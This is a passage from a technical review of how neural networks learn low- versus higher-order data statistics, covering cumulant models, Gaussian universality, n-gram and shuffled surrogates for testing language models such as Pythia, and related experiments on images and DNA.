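$$x = \sqrt{\beta_u}\,a\,u + \sqrt{\beta_v}\,b\,v + z.$$

The directions $u$ and $v$ are fixed, $a$ is a standard normal number, $b$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $z$ is Gaussian noise. The inputs vary more along $u$ than in other directions, so the covariance reveals $u$. Along $v$, the model reduces the noise just enough to keep the variance at 1. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, only higher-order statistics reveal $v$, starting with a fourth cumulant of $-2\beta_v^2$, so a Gaussian clone contains no information about $v$. In a photograph, $u$ would correspond to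 a broad light-to-dark gradient and $v$ to a small edge.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* analyses a one-neuron denoiser that sees a new example at every step. The overlap $\alpha$ between its weights and a pattern measures how well it has learnt that pattern. With random starting weights, $\alpha$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$. Each step increases $\alpha$ by about $\eta\alpha^{k-1}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $k$ is the lowest order of statistic that reveals the pattern and that the training can use. This increase is proportional to $\alpha$ for $u$, where $k=2$, but to $\alpha^3$ for $v$, where $k=4$, and $\alpha^3$ is very small at the start.

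A rough calculation gives the number of examples needed. Each step also adds noise in the other $d$ directions. The program then rescales the weights to length 1, which shrinks the overlap by about $\eta^2 d\alpha$. The gain exceeds this loss only if $\eta$ is below about $\alpha^{k-2}/d$, which is $d^{-k/2}$ at the start. At that step size, the overlap needs about $1/(\eta\alpha^{k-2}) = d^{k-1}$ steps before it starts to grow quickly.

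Bardone and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors. The denoiser learns the covariance pattern from a number of examples roughly linear in the dimension $d$, but it needs at least the order of $d^3$ examples to learn the fourth-cumulant pattern. With ten times as many dimensions, it needs about ten times as many examples for the covariance pattern and about a thousand times as many for the fourth-cumulant pattern.

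These rates are much too slow to explain how networks learn from real images. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and $1{,}024^3$ is about a billion. Yet the U-Net described earlier began to benefit from higher-order statistics after two passes through the data, or about 100,000 images. The theorem gives growth rates, not exact counts, but the gap is large, and Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that even a rate of $d^2$ would not fully explain it.

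The proposed explanation is that simple and complex patterns in real data tend to occur together. If $a$ and $b$ are positively correlated, the denoiser can learn both patterns from a roughly linear number of examples, provided its random starting weights have overlaps of the same sign with $u$ and $v$. Once the weights align with $u$, training pushes them much more strongly towards $v$. However, under the model's equation, correlating $a$ with $b$ also creates a covariance between the directions $u$ and $v$, so part of the speed-up comes from making the complex pattern detectable from second-order statistics.

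The cubic rate also depends on the learning method. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied data whose only pattern was a higher-order cumulant. In their experiments, neural networks learnt to distinguish these data from plain noise with about $d^2$ examples. With the same amount of data, random-feature models, which keep their first layer at random values and train only the last, did no better than guessing. Without the rescaling step, the weights of a one-neuron denoiser with many common activation functions shrink towards zero, and the denoiser never finds $v$. Wide networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD, avoided this problem in simulations with 100 dimensions.

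### Adjustable cumulants

The mixed cumulant model fixes the kind of non-Gaussian structure in advance. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* makes it adjustable by passing Gaussian numbers $z$ through a polynomial:

$$x_i = c_0 + c_1 z_i + c_2(z_i^2-1) + c_3(z_i^3-3z_i).$$

With $c_2=c_3=0$ the data are Gaussian, and other values add higher-order cumulants. A network with 512 hidden units learnt to distinguish 128-coordinate data of this kind from standard Gaussian noise. The researchers compared its loss on these data with its loss on matched Gaussian data, as described earlier. The two losses agreed when both coefficients were zero, as they must. When the coefficients were nonzero, the losses were similar early in training, but later the loss on the non-Gaussian data was lower.

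This supports the conjecture in a second setting, but the coefficients don't control the statistics independently. The variance of each coordinate is $c_1^2+2c_2^2+6c_3^2$, so increasing a higher-order coefficient also changes the variance. Comparing each dataset with its own matched Gaussian avoids this problem, but comparing datasets with different coefficients doesn't. The claim that some choice of coefficients can produce any list of cumulants is also too strong, since no distribution has a fourth cumulant below minus twice its squared variance.

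The coordinates in this test are independent, so all the higher-order structure lies within single coordinates. A second test used a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts, whose pixels do depend on each other, and gave the same order of learning.

### When Gaussian data give the same error

Some models never get past learning simple statistics, however long they train. Their error on real data equals their error on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Theorists call this equality Gaussian universality and usually prove it in the limit of many dimensions and many examples.

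The usual reason is that such a model's output depends on an input only through its score, a weighted sum of many coordinates. Sums of many weakly related terms tend to be normally distributed, whatever the distributions of the individual terms. If the input consists of independent coin tosses with values ±1 and the squared weights add up to 1, the fourth cumulant of the score is $-2\sum_i w_i^4$. With equal weights on 3,072 coordinates, this is −0.0007 and the score is practically Gaussian. With all the weight on one coordinate, it is −2 and the score is a single coin toss. Universality therefore holds as long as the weights don't single out a direction in which the data are clearly non-Gaussian.

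Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a result of this kind for data from a one-layer generator, assuming that no student weight is too large and that the generator's outputs are only weakly correlated. They conjectured that the result also holds for deep generators. Equations that used only covariances accurately predicted the test error of a two-layer network throughout training on images from generators trained on CIFAR-10. However, the labels in these experiments came from a random function of the generator's hidden inputs rather than from what the images showed.

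Universality can also come from using squared error, because for linear models, such as the linear denoisers mentioned earlier, the average squared error doesn't depend on whether the scores are Gaussian. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, consider inputs where each coordinate's distribution has two peaks. A linear model trained with squared error had the same test error on these inputs as on matched Gaussian ones, although its scores were visibly non-Gaussian. When they mixed some absolute error into the loss, the Gaussian prediction failed. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) also finds that squared loss has a special role in classification.

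Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Gaussian data all you need?* that a single Gaussian is enough for data that form several clusters if all clusters have the same covariance and the rule that sets the labels is unrelated to the clusters' positions. If either condition is violated, a single Gaussian can be inadequate, and even a slight relationship between labels and clusters is enough to cause this. An exception is linear regression with almost no penalty on large weights and more examples than dimensions. Its error is the same as on Gaussian data, whatever the labels, if the clusters have equal, uncorrelated noise.

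The Gaussian theory also predicted both training and test error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 when the labels came from a random linear rule and a random-feature map had scrambled the pixels. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels it still predicted the training error but not the test error, probably because different groups of images have different covariances. These successes don't carry over directly to object recognition, where the labels are strongly related to the groups, since photographs of ships resemble each other more than they resemble photographs of frogs.

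The clones in earlier sections use one Gaussian per class, which is less restrictive. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) finds that such mixtures give the right errors in a range of settings, including random features and GAN images. Adding more Gaussians can capture more of the data's structure. Refinetti and colleagues grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and trained LeNet on clones with two or ten Gaussians. Both clones were equally good substitutes for the real images at first, but the one with ten Gaussians eventually led to higher accuracy.

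Universality can also fail with more data and larger models. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied random-feature models in which the numbers of features and examples grow as $d^2$ instead of $d$. They compared labels that depend on a single direction in the input with labels that depend on many. The Gaussian theory predicts the same error for both. This prediction was correct for labels that depend on many directions, but it failed for single-direction labels whenever the training loss or the test loss was not squared error. Adding a few non-Gaussian components along that single direction to the Gaussian model made its predictions correct again.

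Universality limits what we can conclude from a surrogate test when the score doesn't change. A model of this kind can score equally well on real data and on the clone even if the real data contain a lot of higher-order structure. For example, a linear model does equally well on the six-coordinate coin data and on their clone, and would do so with or without the triple. To show that the data lack useful higher-order structure, we would need a model that can exploit such structure, and evidence that it does so on similar data known to contain it.

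Equal average losses can also hide differences in a model's behaviour. A score that is always +1 or −1 has the same average square as a standard normal score, but only the normal score ever exceeds 1.5 in magnitude, which it does 13% of the time. Comparing the whole distribution of outputs is therefore worthwhile, especially when the loss is squared error.

### Is the bias in the networks or in the data?

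*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) raises the objection from the previous section that networks may learn low-order patterns first only because these are more common in the data. Language models learn single-word frequencies before longer runs of words, which would fit either explanation.

The structure of photographs makes the objection plausible. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that this structure is an essential part of why networks learn from images so well. In the woodland photographs they describe, the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a wave ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. A few broad gradients therefore account for much of the variation, and a covariance captures those easily. Quirke and Belrose's result for ConvNeXt also fits the objection.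 ConvNeXt learned almost as fast on data without most low-order class differences, but it should have slowed down more if it had to learn low-order statistics first.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. In the mixed cumulant model, every input contains both patterns, and the denoiser still learns the covariance pattern first when the two are independent. That result is for a single neuron, and we don't know how much of the order in which deep networks learn statistics has the same cause.

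To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary frequency and order independently. Ordinary data don't allow this, because any combination of three features contains pairs that are at least as common, but data made from coin tosses do. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all fair coins worth +1 or −1. In 20% of examples, $x_1x_2$ is set equal to the label $y$, and in 80%, chosen independently, $x_3x_4x_5$ is set equal to it. Otherwise the products are random. No pair within the triple carries any information about the label, so the third-order pattern is four times as common as the second-order one. During training, the experimenter flips the sign of $x_2$ or of $x_3$ in test inputs and records which flip changes the network's answers.

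If only frequency matters, the network should start to use the triple first, whatever $d$ is. If order matters, the pair should gain an advantage as $d$ grows. By the rough calculation above, going from 100 to 1,000 coordinates would multiply the examples needed by about ten for the pair and a hundred for the triple. The network might then use the triple first in small inputs and the pair first in large ones, which would mean both explanations are partly right.

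## Do language models use more than short word sequences?

Trained language models use much more than short word sequences, although early in training they use little else. They first learn how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, and only later use longer stretches of text. Image networks go through similar stages, but a fully trained language model is harder to test with matched synthetic data, because it can infer the statistics of synthetic text while reading it.

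A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how well the model predicted the actual token, so a test needs only surrogate text, without class labels.

### Sampling from an n-gram model

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Single tokens are unigrams, pairs are bigrams and triples are trigrams. An n-gram model uses counts from real text to give the probability of each possible next token after the previous n − 1 tokens. Text drawn from these probabilities, one token at a time, keeps the n-gram frequencies of the real text and is otherwise as random as possible.

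Suppose the real text contains only the sentences "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", without punctuation, and a coin toss decides which comes next. Each of the three words makes up a third of the text. Half the time, "dogs" opens a sentence and "chase" follows. Otherwise it ends a sentence, and the next word is "dogs" or "cats" with equal probability. Counting all the pairs gives this table:

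| Current word | Next is "dogs" | Next is "chase" | Next is "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| chase | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| cats | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

To sample by hand, we start with a word, say "dogs", and draw random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first is 0.61, the next word is "chase", because 0.61 falls between 0.25 and 0.75, the range for "chase" in the top row. In the row for "chase", a draw of 0.20 gives "dogs". That returns us to the top row, where a draw of 0.83 gives "cats". The surrogate text so far is "dogs chase dogs cats". Every pair in it occurs in the real text, but "dogs chase dogs" never does.

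A unigram model would draw each word independently and might produce "chase chase dogs". A trigram model reproduces this particular text perfectly, because we can always tell from the last two words where we are in the sentence and who is chasing. Entropy falls from 1.58 bits per word for unigram text to 1.33 for bigram text and 0.33 for the real text, which involves only one coin toss every three words.

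### N-gram frequencies as moments

Words aren't numbers, so it isn't obvious what the mean or covariance of a text would be. Belrose and colleagues solve this with one-hot vectors, which have one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary. The coordinate for the word in question is 1 and the others are 0. In the example, "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$(1,0,0\;|\;0,1,0\;|\;0,0,1).$$

The average of the first coordinate is the probability that the first word is "dogs", which is 1/3. The product of the first and fifth coordinates is 1 only if the first word is "dogs" and the second is "chase", so its average is the frequency of that bigram, 1/6. In general, the product of several coordinates is 1 only if all the corresponding words appear in their places, so its average is the probability that they do. Raising a coordinate to a higher power doesn't change it, since it is always 0 or 1. Belrose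 and colleagues prove that the moments of these vectors are exactly the n-gram frequencies.

A language model first multiplies each one-hot vector by a learned matrix to get a list of numbers called an embedding. This step is linear, so if two sources of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to order $k$, their embeddings have the same moments up to order $k$.

However, the theorem uses a broad definition of an n-gram that includes skip-grams, which leave gaps between the tokens, as in "the __ dog". In our example, the product of the first and seventh coordinates gives the frequency of "dogs __ dogs", which is zero in the real text but 1/8 in the bigram text. This frequency is a second-order moment, just like the frequency of "dogs chase".

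Belrose and colleagues left skip-grams (pairs of non-adjacent tokens) out of their experiments because they would take too much memory and storage. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible adjacent pairs, and each further distance would need another table. Bigram text therefore preserves less of the original data's pairwise structure than a Gaussian clone of an image, which matches distant pairs of pixels as well as neighbouring ones.

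### Pythia's loss on n-gram text

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developer, EleutherAI, published the training text, called the Pile, and copies of each model saved throughout training. The researchers counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, and trigrams and 4-grams in part of it. They then sampled sequences of 2,049 tokens from n-gram models built from these counts and measured the saved copies' loss on these sequences.

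On unigram and bigram text, Pythia's loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, reaching it earlier on unigram text. The loss then rose by less than it had fallen until about step 1,024, and fell again after that. Both low points came within the first 0.2% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

The lowest average loss any model can reach on text generated by an n-gram model is the n-gram model's entropy, which is 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. The loss above this minimum measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the n-gram model. Pythia's lowest loss was higher on unigram text than on bigram text, but 0.85 bits per byte of that gap comes from the texts' different entropies.

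The rise after the low point is what we would expect from a model that has begun to use longer sequences. In the example, such a model might learn to give "cats" a probability of 99% after "dogs chase". In bigram text, however, "dogs" comes next half the time, and the model's loss is then 6.6 bits. Its average loss on the word after "dogs chase" is 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that used only the bigram table.

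On trigram and 4-gram text the loss never rose, though on trigram text it levelled off at about the same stage. These surrogates have more in common with real text, and some of their text may be copied directly from it. Many three-token sequences occur only once in a limited sample, so a 4-gram model has only one continuation for them and reproduces the original.

The pattern hardly changed when Belrose and colleagues used other training runs of the smaller models, which started from different random weights. They also trained versions of the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters in which the learning rate increased more slowly at the start, but this didn't consistently change the shape of the curves.

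### Learning the source from the context

Language models can adjust their predictions to the text they are reading, which researchers call in-context learning. A long stretch of bigram text contains a lot of information about how it was made, so the second fall in loss doesn't mean that the models went back to relying on single words and word pairs.

Parts of the network called induction heads can use this information. They find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For adjacent pairs, *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the output as

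$$\hat p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ has followed } a}{\text{number of times } a \text{ has had a successor}},$$

with both counts taken from the current sequence. If "chase" has come up ten times and "dogs" followed it six times, the prediction for "dogs" is 60%. This is a bigram model fitted to the context, and it works whatever the training text was like.

Exact counts become unreliable for longer contexts, which may have occurred only once or never. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how a two-layer transformer, a small version of the standard language-model architecture, can get around this by also counting partial matches:

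$$\hat p(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} w_s}{\sum_s w_s}.$$

Here $x_s$ is the token at an earlier position $s$, and its weight $w_s$ increases with how closely the tokens before $x_s$ match the current context. Suppose the current context is "dogs chase" and each matching word multiplies the weight by ten. If "dogs chase" was followed by "cats" twice and "cats chase" was followed by "dogs" five times, "cats" gets a total weight of 2 × 100 = 200 and "dogs" gets 5 × 10 = 50. Ignoring other positions, the predicted probability of "cats" is 80%. Counting only exact matches would give 100%, and counting everything that followed "chase" equally would give 29%. D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from randomly drawn n-gram models and found the attention patterns that this construction predicts.

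Belrose and colleagues checked for in-context learning by measuring the loss at each position in the sequence. If a model relies only on fixed word-pair statistics from training, its average loss should be about the same at position 100 as at position 2,000. If it is learning from the context, its average loss should be lower at later positions.

Early in training, the largest Pythia model had the same loss at every position in a sequence. Later checkpoints had lower loss towards the end of each sequence. The model showed some in-context learning on unigram text by step 1,000 and more after step 8,000, but on bigram text it showed this only after step 8,000. The loss also rose over the first few tokens of each sequence, probably because the synthetic text at first looks the same as real text. A single token of unigram text looks normal, as do the first two tokens of bigram text.

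Other work supports part of this timing. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 in the seven Pythia models it examined. This is close to the point where the loss on n-gram text starts to fall again. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that transformers trained on bigram-type sequences first estimate the frequencies of single tokens from the context, and only later the frequencies of token pairs.

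The timing for bigram text is still puzzling, because the overall loss begins to fall thousands of steps before the loss by position shows clear in-context learning. Estimating single-token frequencies from the context might help a little on bigram text too, but measurements from only six saved copies aren't enough to tell. Belrose and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Disabling the induction heads and measuring how much the loss rises would be a more direct test.

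A falling loss along the sequence also has two possible explanations. The model may be counting pairs in the context, although a sequence of 2,049 tokens contains only 2,048 pairs, far too few to learn most of a bigram table. Or it may detect that the text makes no sense beyond neighbouring words and switch to pair statistics learned in training. Researchers could separate the two by replacing every token with another according to a fixed random list. The English pair statistics from training would then be useless, so any remaining fall in loss would have to come from the context.

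Under either explanation, a low loss late in training doesn't show which statistics the model uses on real text. The early low point is better evidence because the loss at that stage didn't depend on position. For a trained model, the most informative tokens are probably those soon after the start of a sequence, where the surrogate already differs from real text but the model has had little chance to adapt.

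### Surrogates with distant interactions

In our example, bigram text loses the link between the first and third words of a sentence. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) builds surrogates that can keep links between distant tokens while limiting how many tokens interact at once.

They generated these surrogates with models that predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. An ordinary transformer combines information from different positions by attention, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Rende and colleagues used factored attention, in which the weights depend only on the positions. With one layer, the score of a candidate token $a$ for the hidden position $i$ is

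$$h_i(a) = \sum_{j\neq i} A_{ij}\,V_{a,s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the visible token at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight of that position, and $V$ is a table of how well tokens go together. The model converts the scores into probabilities. Each visible token contributes separately, so the model can represent only interactions between two tokens, the hidden one and one other. This corresponds to a distribution over whole sequences whose exponent is a sum of pair terms, as in the maximum-entropy formula for pairs. But all pairs of positions share the same table $V$, so a single layer can't match every pair frequency exactly.

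To include more tokens, Rende and colleagues stacked layers and squared the values between them. Squaring a sum produces products of two terms, so with two layers the hidden token can interact with two visible tokens at once. Every further layer doubles that number. With $n$ layers, the highest order of interaction is

$$2^{n-1}+1,$$

which gives 2, 3, 5 and 9 for one to four layers and 33 for six. (One of their appendices has $n+1$ instead, but that contradicts both the derivation and the orders they report.)

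In practice the limit is less strict than in the formula. To keep training stable, Rende and colleagues also rescaled the values in each layer, dividing by a quantity that can depend on many tokens at once. This can introduce some higher-order interactions.

Sampling is harder than with n-gram models because a model that fills in one hidden token doesn't directly give the probability of a whole sequence. Rende and colleagues started from real test sequences. They repeatedly hid one token, drew a replacement from the model, and accepted or rejected it by a standard rule, doing this 20 times for each position. One of the children's stories produced by a two-layer model includes the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Continuing to 70 rounds barely changed the loss of a separately trained model, but they can't rule out leftover correlations.

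They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on surrogates of different orders throughout training. Like the surrogate generators, the transformer predicted hidden tokens. The vocabulary had only 500 tokens, and each sequence was 64 tokens long. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the losses on the surrogates were close. After about 60 passes, the loss on the low-order surrogates stopped improving, while the loss on the high-order surrogate kept falling.

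The same thing happened with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The losses on the surrogates stayed close to each other for about 6,000 steps. The loss then improved little after 10,000 steps on third-order surrogates and after 30,000 steps on ninth-order surrogates. On surrogates of order 33, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. A small GPT-type model, which predicts the next token as Pythia does, stopped improving on low-order surrogates within 500 steps but continued to improve on higher-order ones.

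These results extend the Pythia findings to interactions between tokens that aren't neighbours. The loss on low-order surrogates levelled off instead of rising, perhaps because these surrogates are closer to real text than bigram text is. Order is measured in tokens, and with a vocabulary of 500, most words consist of several tokens, so a third-order interaction on WikiText-103 may lie within a single word.

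### N-gram predictions on real text

Researchers can avoid the problem of in-context learning from artificial text by comparing a language model's predictions with n-gram probabilities on real sentences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports this comparison for more than 1,400 saved copies of language models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The researchers also trained small models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The test sentences came from the web and were not in the models' training data.

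In every type of model, the predictions first correlated most strongly with unigram probabilities, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams increased, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. These measures explained the most variance early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. Later they explained less, but still at least half, even in the largest models.

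Any good predictor will give common phrases high probabilities, whatever information it uses, so this result doesn't mean that half of a large model's predictions come from n-grams. In the regression, however, frequent words received more probability than their 5-gram statistics would justify, which is better evidence that simple word frequency still influences the predictions.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares a language model's predictions with a larger set of n-gram rules. It reports that the best rule for each token gave the same top prediction as the model in up to 68–79% of cases, depending on the dataset and how the rule was chosen. Choosing a rule separately for each token makes agreement easier to achieve, so the agreement describes the predictions without showing how the model made them.

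In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for bigram statistics inside trained models. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a program to choose which to keep and which to set to zero, aiming to reproduce bigram predictions with as few weights as possible. About 10 million weights were enough in every model, up to one billion parameters. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the losses from 0.17% of the weights, excluding those that encode the tokens, had a correlation of 0.959 with a bigram model's losses, compared with 0.632 for the full network.

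When Chang and Bergen removed these weights instead, the model's loss on real text increased drastically, and it generated only one common token, repeatedly. Removing the same number of weights at random from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The bigram subnetwork was also most accurate more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's predictions most resembled those of a bigram model. Models evidently retain pair statistics after learning to use other information, which would allow them to rely on these statistics when processing bigram text.

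It's less clear why removing the weights damages the model. Most of them are in the first layer, which turns information about the current token into information about likely next tokens, and all later layers depend on its output. The model may fail because it has lost this conversion, not because it needs the pair frequencies themselves. The search method can also partly produce bigram behaviour in untrained networks, although less accurately.

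### Larger and newer models

The evidence on training comes from models that are small by current standards. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish copies saved during training, so outside researchers can't plot the same loss curves for them. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* treats it as intuitively clear that the best language models go well beyond n-gram rules, because people use them for tasks that require much more. It doesn't test those models.

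In-context learning is likely to be an even bigger obstacle to testing such models with n-gram text. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to continue sequences of the letters A, B and C. Each letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters according to invented probabilities, so knowledge of English didn't help. When each letter depended on up to four previous letters, the continuations often followed the source better than they could have if the models had used only single-letter frequencies. Most models did much worse when each letter depended on the previous eight.

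Three letters can form 81 contexts of length four, so each occurs about 25 times on average in a sequence of 2,048 letters. There are 6,561 contexts of length eight, and most occur rarely or never. A simple counting program still did comparatively well at length eight, so the sequences contained usable information. Giving the models the probabilities directly didn't consistently solve the problem, so some of the difficulty lies in following a long rule while generating text. A test that measured loss might show that the models can infer longer dependencies than they can reproduce.

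## What does shuffling a sequence reveal?

Shuffling a real sequence keeps every item and changes only the order, whereas the n-gram models of the previous section generate new text. If a model does as well on shuffled sequences as on real ones, it may not rely on order. That conclusion depends on the kind of shuffle and on whether researchers used shuffled data to train the model or only to test it.

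### What each kind of shuffle keeps

| Shuffle | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sequence | The length and the count of each item | Almost everything that depends on order |
| One fixed order for all sequences | All the information | Which items are neighbours |
| A random order within short blocks | The counts in each block and every item's rough position | The order within blocks |
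| A random order of short runs, moved whole | The order within each run | The order of the runs |
| A random order with the same adjacent pairs | The count of every adjacent pair, and so of every item | Most longer patterns |

A random shuffle is a constrained surrogate because it matches the counts in each sequence exactly. A shuffled sentence about ships may still contain both "harbour" and "sail". Text sampled from single-word frequencies matches those counts only on average, and it mixes words from unrelated subjects.

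A single fixed order only works for sequences of equal length. Sentences vary in length, so Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, use a different fixed order for each length. All five-token sentences, for example, are rearranged in the same way. They also try an order that takes every other token first, then the rest. Applied to whole words, it turns "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" into "He his messy cleans very bookshelf".

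### Keeping adjacent pairs in DNA

DNA is a sequence of four letters, A, C, G and T, and some adjacent pairs are much rarer than others. In human DNA, C comes directly before G far less often than it would if the letters were in random order. A plain shuffle removes this pattern along with every other pattern in the letters' order, so biologists often use shuffles that keep the count of every adjacent pair.

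*uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that does this by treating the sequence as a walk from letter to letter. For example, the adjacent pairs in GATTACA are GA, AT, TT, TA, AC and CA.

1. For each letter, list the letters that follow it. A follows G, T and C follow A, T and A follow T, and A follows C.
2. For every letter except the one that ends the sequence, choose which follower to use last. These last steps must lead to the final letter from everywhere. Here T has to save A for last, and G and C have no choice.
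3. Put the remaining followers in random order. In this example, the only open question is whether A leads first to T or to C.
4. Start at the first letter and walk, using up each list in order.

If A leads first to C, the walk gives GACATTA, which has the same six pairs. Without step 2, T might lead to A first, and the walk would get stuck at GATACA with one T left over. The letters of GATTACA can be arranged in 420 different orders, but only GATTACA and GACATTA have these six pairs. Longer sequences allow many more orders with the right pairs. They also allow several sets of last steps, and the program draws one set at random in a way that makes all permitted sequences equally likely.

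A long stretch of DNA can be rich in C and G at one end and poor in them at the other, and shuffling the whole stretch evens this out. *BiasAway*, a program for generating background sequences, can therefore shuffle within a sliding window, 100 letters wide by default.

Such backgrounds are useful for testing models that predict, for example, how strongly a protein binds to a piece of DNA. In global importance analysis, researchers plant a motif, a short pattern such as a suspected binding site, in many background sequences $b_i$ and average the change in the model's prediction $f$:

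$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(b_i \text{ with motif}) - f(b_i)\big].$$

If planting a motif raises the average prediction from 0.2 to 0.7, the motif's importance is 0.5. Averaging matters because any single background may by chance contain something that strengthens or weakens the effect. Researchers can also plant two motifs together. If each adds 0.1 alone but the two add 0.5 together, the model has learned an interaction between them. The method shows how a motif can affect the prediction in a neutral setting. Testing whether the model relies on the motif in a real stretch of DNA would require altering it there.

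### The same pixel order for every image

Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way loses no information, since anyone who knows the order can undo it. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan trained and tested new networks on images all scrambled in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.3%. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, scored 59.3% on both the original and the scrambled images.

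The fully connected network starts from random weights, so the order of its input pixels makes no difference. The convolutional network slides 3 × 3 pixel filters across the image and uses the same weights everywhere. This works well when neighbouring pixels are related and the same kind of edge can occur anywhere. After scrambling, each filter covers nine pixels from unrelated parts of the picture, and the network loses its whole advantage of almost 30 points.

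Scrambling only relabels the positions, so the classes still differ as much as before in their means, covariances and every higher cumulant. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the architecture depends on related pixels being close together, not which order of statistics the network uses. When Ivan replaced the convolutional layers with two that had wider filters, accuracy on the scrambled images rose to 62%.

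On MNIST, the convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 98.2%, probably because the digits are centred, so a network can do well using the brightness of particular pixels.

These networks were all trained on scrambled images. A fully connected network trained on ordinary photographs would fail on scrambled ones too, because its weights would apply to the wrong pixels.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

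The best-known dispute about word order also concerns models trained on shuffled data. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. For pretraining, the long first stage, they used books and Wikipedia but randomly shuffled the words within each sentence. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task, with the words in their normal order.

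The model pretrained on shuffled text was on average only 3.3 percentage points less accurate than one pretrained on ordinary text. When Sinha and colleagues kept runs of up to four words intact while shuffling, the difference shrank to 1.3 points. They concluded that pretraining helps mostly because the model learns which words occur together, and much less because it learns grammar.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues replied by testing the same models on harder tasks. The table combines accuracies from both papers.

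| Pretraining | Entailment (MNLI) | Paraphrase (PAWS) | Reading (ReCoRD) | Pronouns (WinoGrande) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 86.1% | 94.5% | 72.8% | 62.9% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 82.6% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 55.7% |
| Words drawn independently by frequency | 71.9% | 58.6% | 30.3% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary text, but no information about positions | 63.4% | 57.2% | 23.5% | 52.7% |

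The pronoun task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The shuffled model keeps less than half of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Ravishankar and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which in English depends on word order. Ravishankar and colleagues also point out that the designers of the reading and pronoun tasks had filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial clues.

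The shuffled model's good results on PAWS seem to contradict this, because PAWS asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. But the model could have learned to use order from the ordinary sentences it saw during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues checked by shuffling the fine-tuning examples too. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences barely changed for two tasks, one of which was spotting duplicate questions, but fell noticeably for the others. PAWS was among the tasks that depended most on order.

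A test without fine-tuning gave a much larger difference. Sinha and colleagues hid the verb in sentences where another noun separates it from its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", and compared the probabilities each model gave to the singular and plural forms. The ordinary model gave the correct form a higher probability 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%. Guessing would give 50%.

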